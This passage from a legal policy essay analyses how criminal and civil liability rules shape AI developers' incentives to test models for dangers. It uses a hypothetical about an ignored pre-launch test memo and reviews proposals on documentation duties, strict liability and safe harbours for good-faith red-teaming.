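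Dana's 400 conversations contain 80,000 turns, so the test would cost only $4,000 at an assumed five cents a turn. A bad result, however, would oblige the company to fix the problem, which could cost far more. Suppose a manager expects a 30 per cent chance of finding a problem that would cost $3 million to fix. Testing then has an expected cost of about $904,000. Under a standard that depends on awareness, skipping the test saves that money and adds almost no criminal risk. Under a standard that punishes failure to test, with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, the fine would have to exceed about $9 million to make testing the cheaper choice. The fine in the Goodmayes case was far smaller. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the manager's conscience, all of which favour testing.

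### What writers on liability propose

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep such records. It quotes a legal guide on corporate documents, which warns that an engineer's email to his supervisor about a design problem may later implicate the company. Dana's memo is the same kind of record. The paper proposes requiring documentation that outsiders can examine, so that a company that keeps no records has already broken a rule.

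*The Watchtower Imperative* notes that companies design their own tests to confirm that a product is ready for launch, not to find as many failures as possible. A duty simply to test would do little about this, because the company in the invented case could point to 5,000 tests, all of the wrong kind. A useful duty would have to require testing on long conversations with at-risk users, or let an independent auditor choose the tests.

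Another proposal would change how courts treat a developer's failure to test. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) would treat deliberately avoiding a reliable test as wilful blindness, and failing to build the standard tests as negligence. It adds that skipping even minimal checks would arguably be evidence of a gross deviation from proper conduct. That would help a prosecutor prove one element of recklessness, but a manager who never thought about the danger would still lack the awareness that recklessness requires.

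Civil negligence law has its own weakness because it gives companies a reason to match their competitors' safety testing but little reason to do more. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a departure from the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. But a developer that runs all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable for a harm those tests didn't cover, according to Noema. If no competitor tests 200-turn conversations, the first company to do so mainly produces evidence that could be used against it.

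Strict civil liability would remove that problem. If a company has to pay for harm whether or not it was careful, a bad test result cannot make it liable, and finding the fault early saves money. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill on this principle in July. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat the largest AI models as products and make the adequacy of testing before release one factor in deciding whether a model is defective. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further, proposing that a developer that keeps its methods secret should have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. Finn's developer could not prove that, and a prosecutor could not prove the opposite. Such a rule may be fair for deciding who pays, but it would be indefensible in a homicide trial, where the defendant is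 entitled to the benefit of the doubt.

### Protecting good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) brought the idea into this debate as a protection for outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) develops it for researchers and auditors who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. They would be protected from lawsuits over authorised testing and from losing their accounts, but would not have blanket immunity. Companies could already promise most of this by contract. Such a protection would have given Erik no defence, but it would have let an independent researcher run Dana's test and warn the public.

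If prosecutors could not use a developer's own test results, they would lose the memo and with it nearly all the evidence that Erik was aware of the danger. Such a rule would encourage the company to run tests but give it no added incentive to act on the results. A bill proposed in Illinois, SB 3444, carries a milder version of this risk. It would shield developers from liability for certain disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would not cover a single suicide, because its threshold is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But a similar rule for smaller harms would excuse negligent developers who had published safety reports.

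A careful company needs less protection than the argument about incentives suggests. Just Security advises developers that their best protection is being able to show they are committed to assessing risks and improving safety. In the version where the fix worked, the 12 failures help the defence because they led the company to delay. On a recklessness charge, a bad result mainly hurts a company that does nothing about it. But under an offence like the GUARD Act's, knowing about a small remaining risk might be enough.

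The best rule would therefore combine a duty to test with a narrow protection. A prosecutor could not use the mere discovery of a failure as proof of fault if the company recorded it promptly, sent it to the person responsible for the release, and either fixed the problem or wrote down a defensible reason for going ahead. The protection would cover Dana's search for failures and the weeks the company spent considering her findings. It would end when Erik cited the launch date in response to a warning that someone could die.
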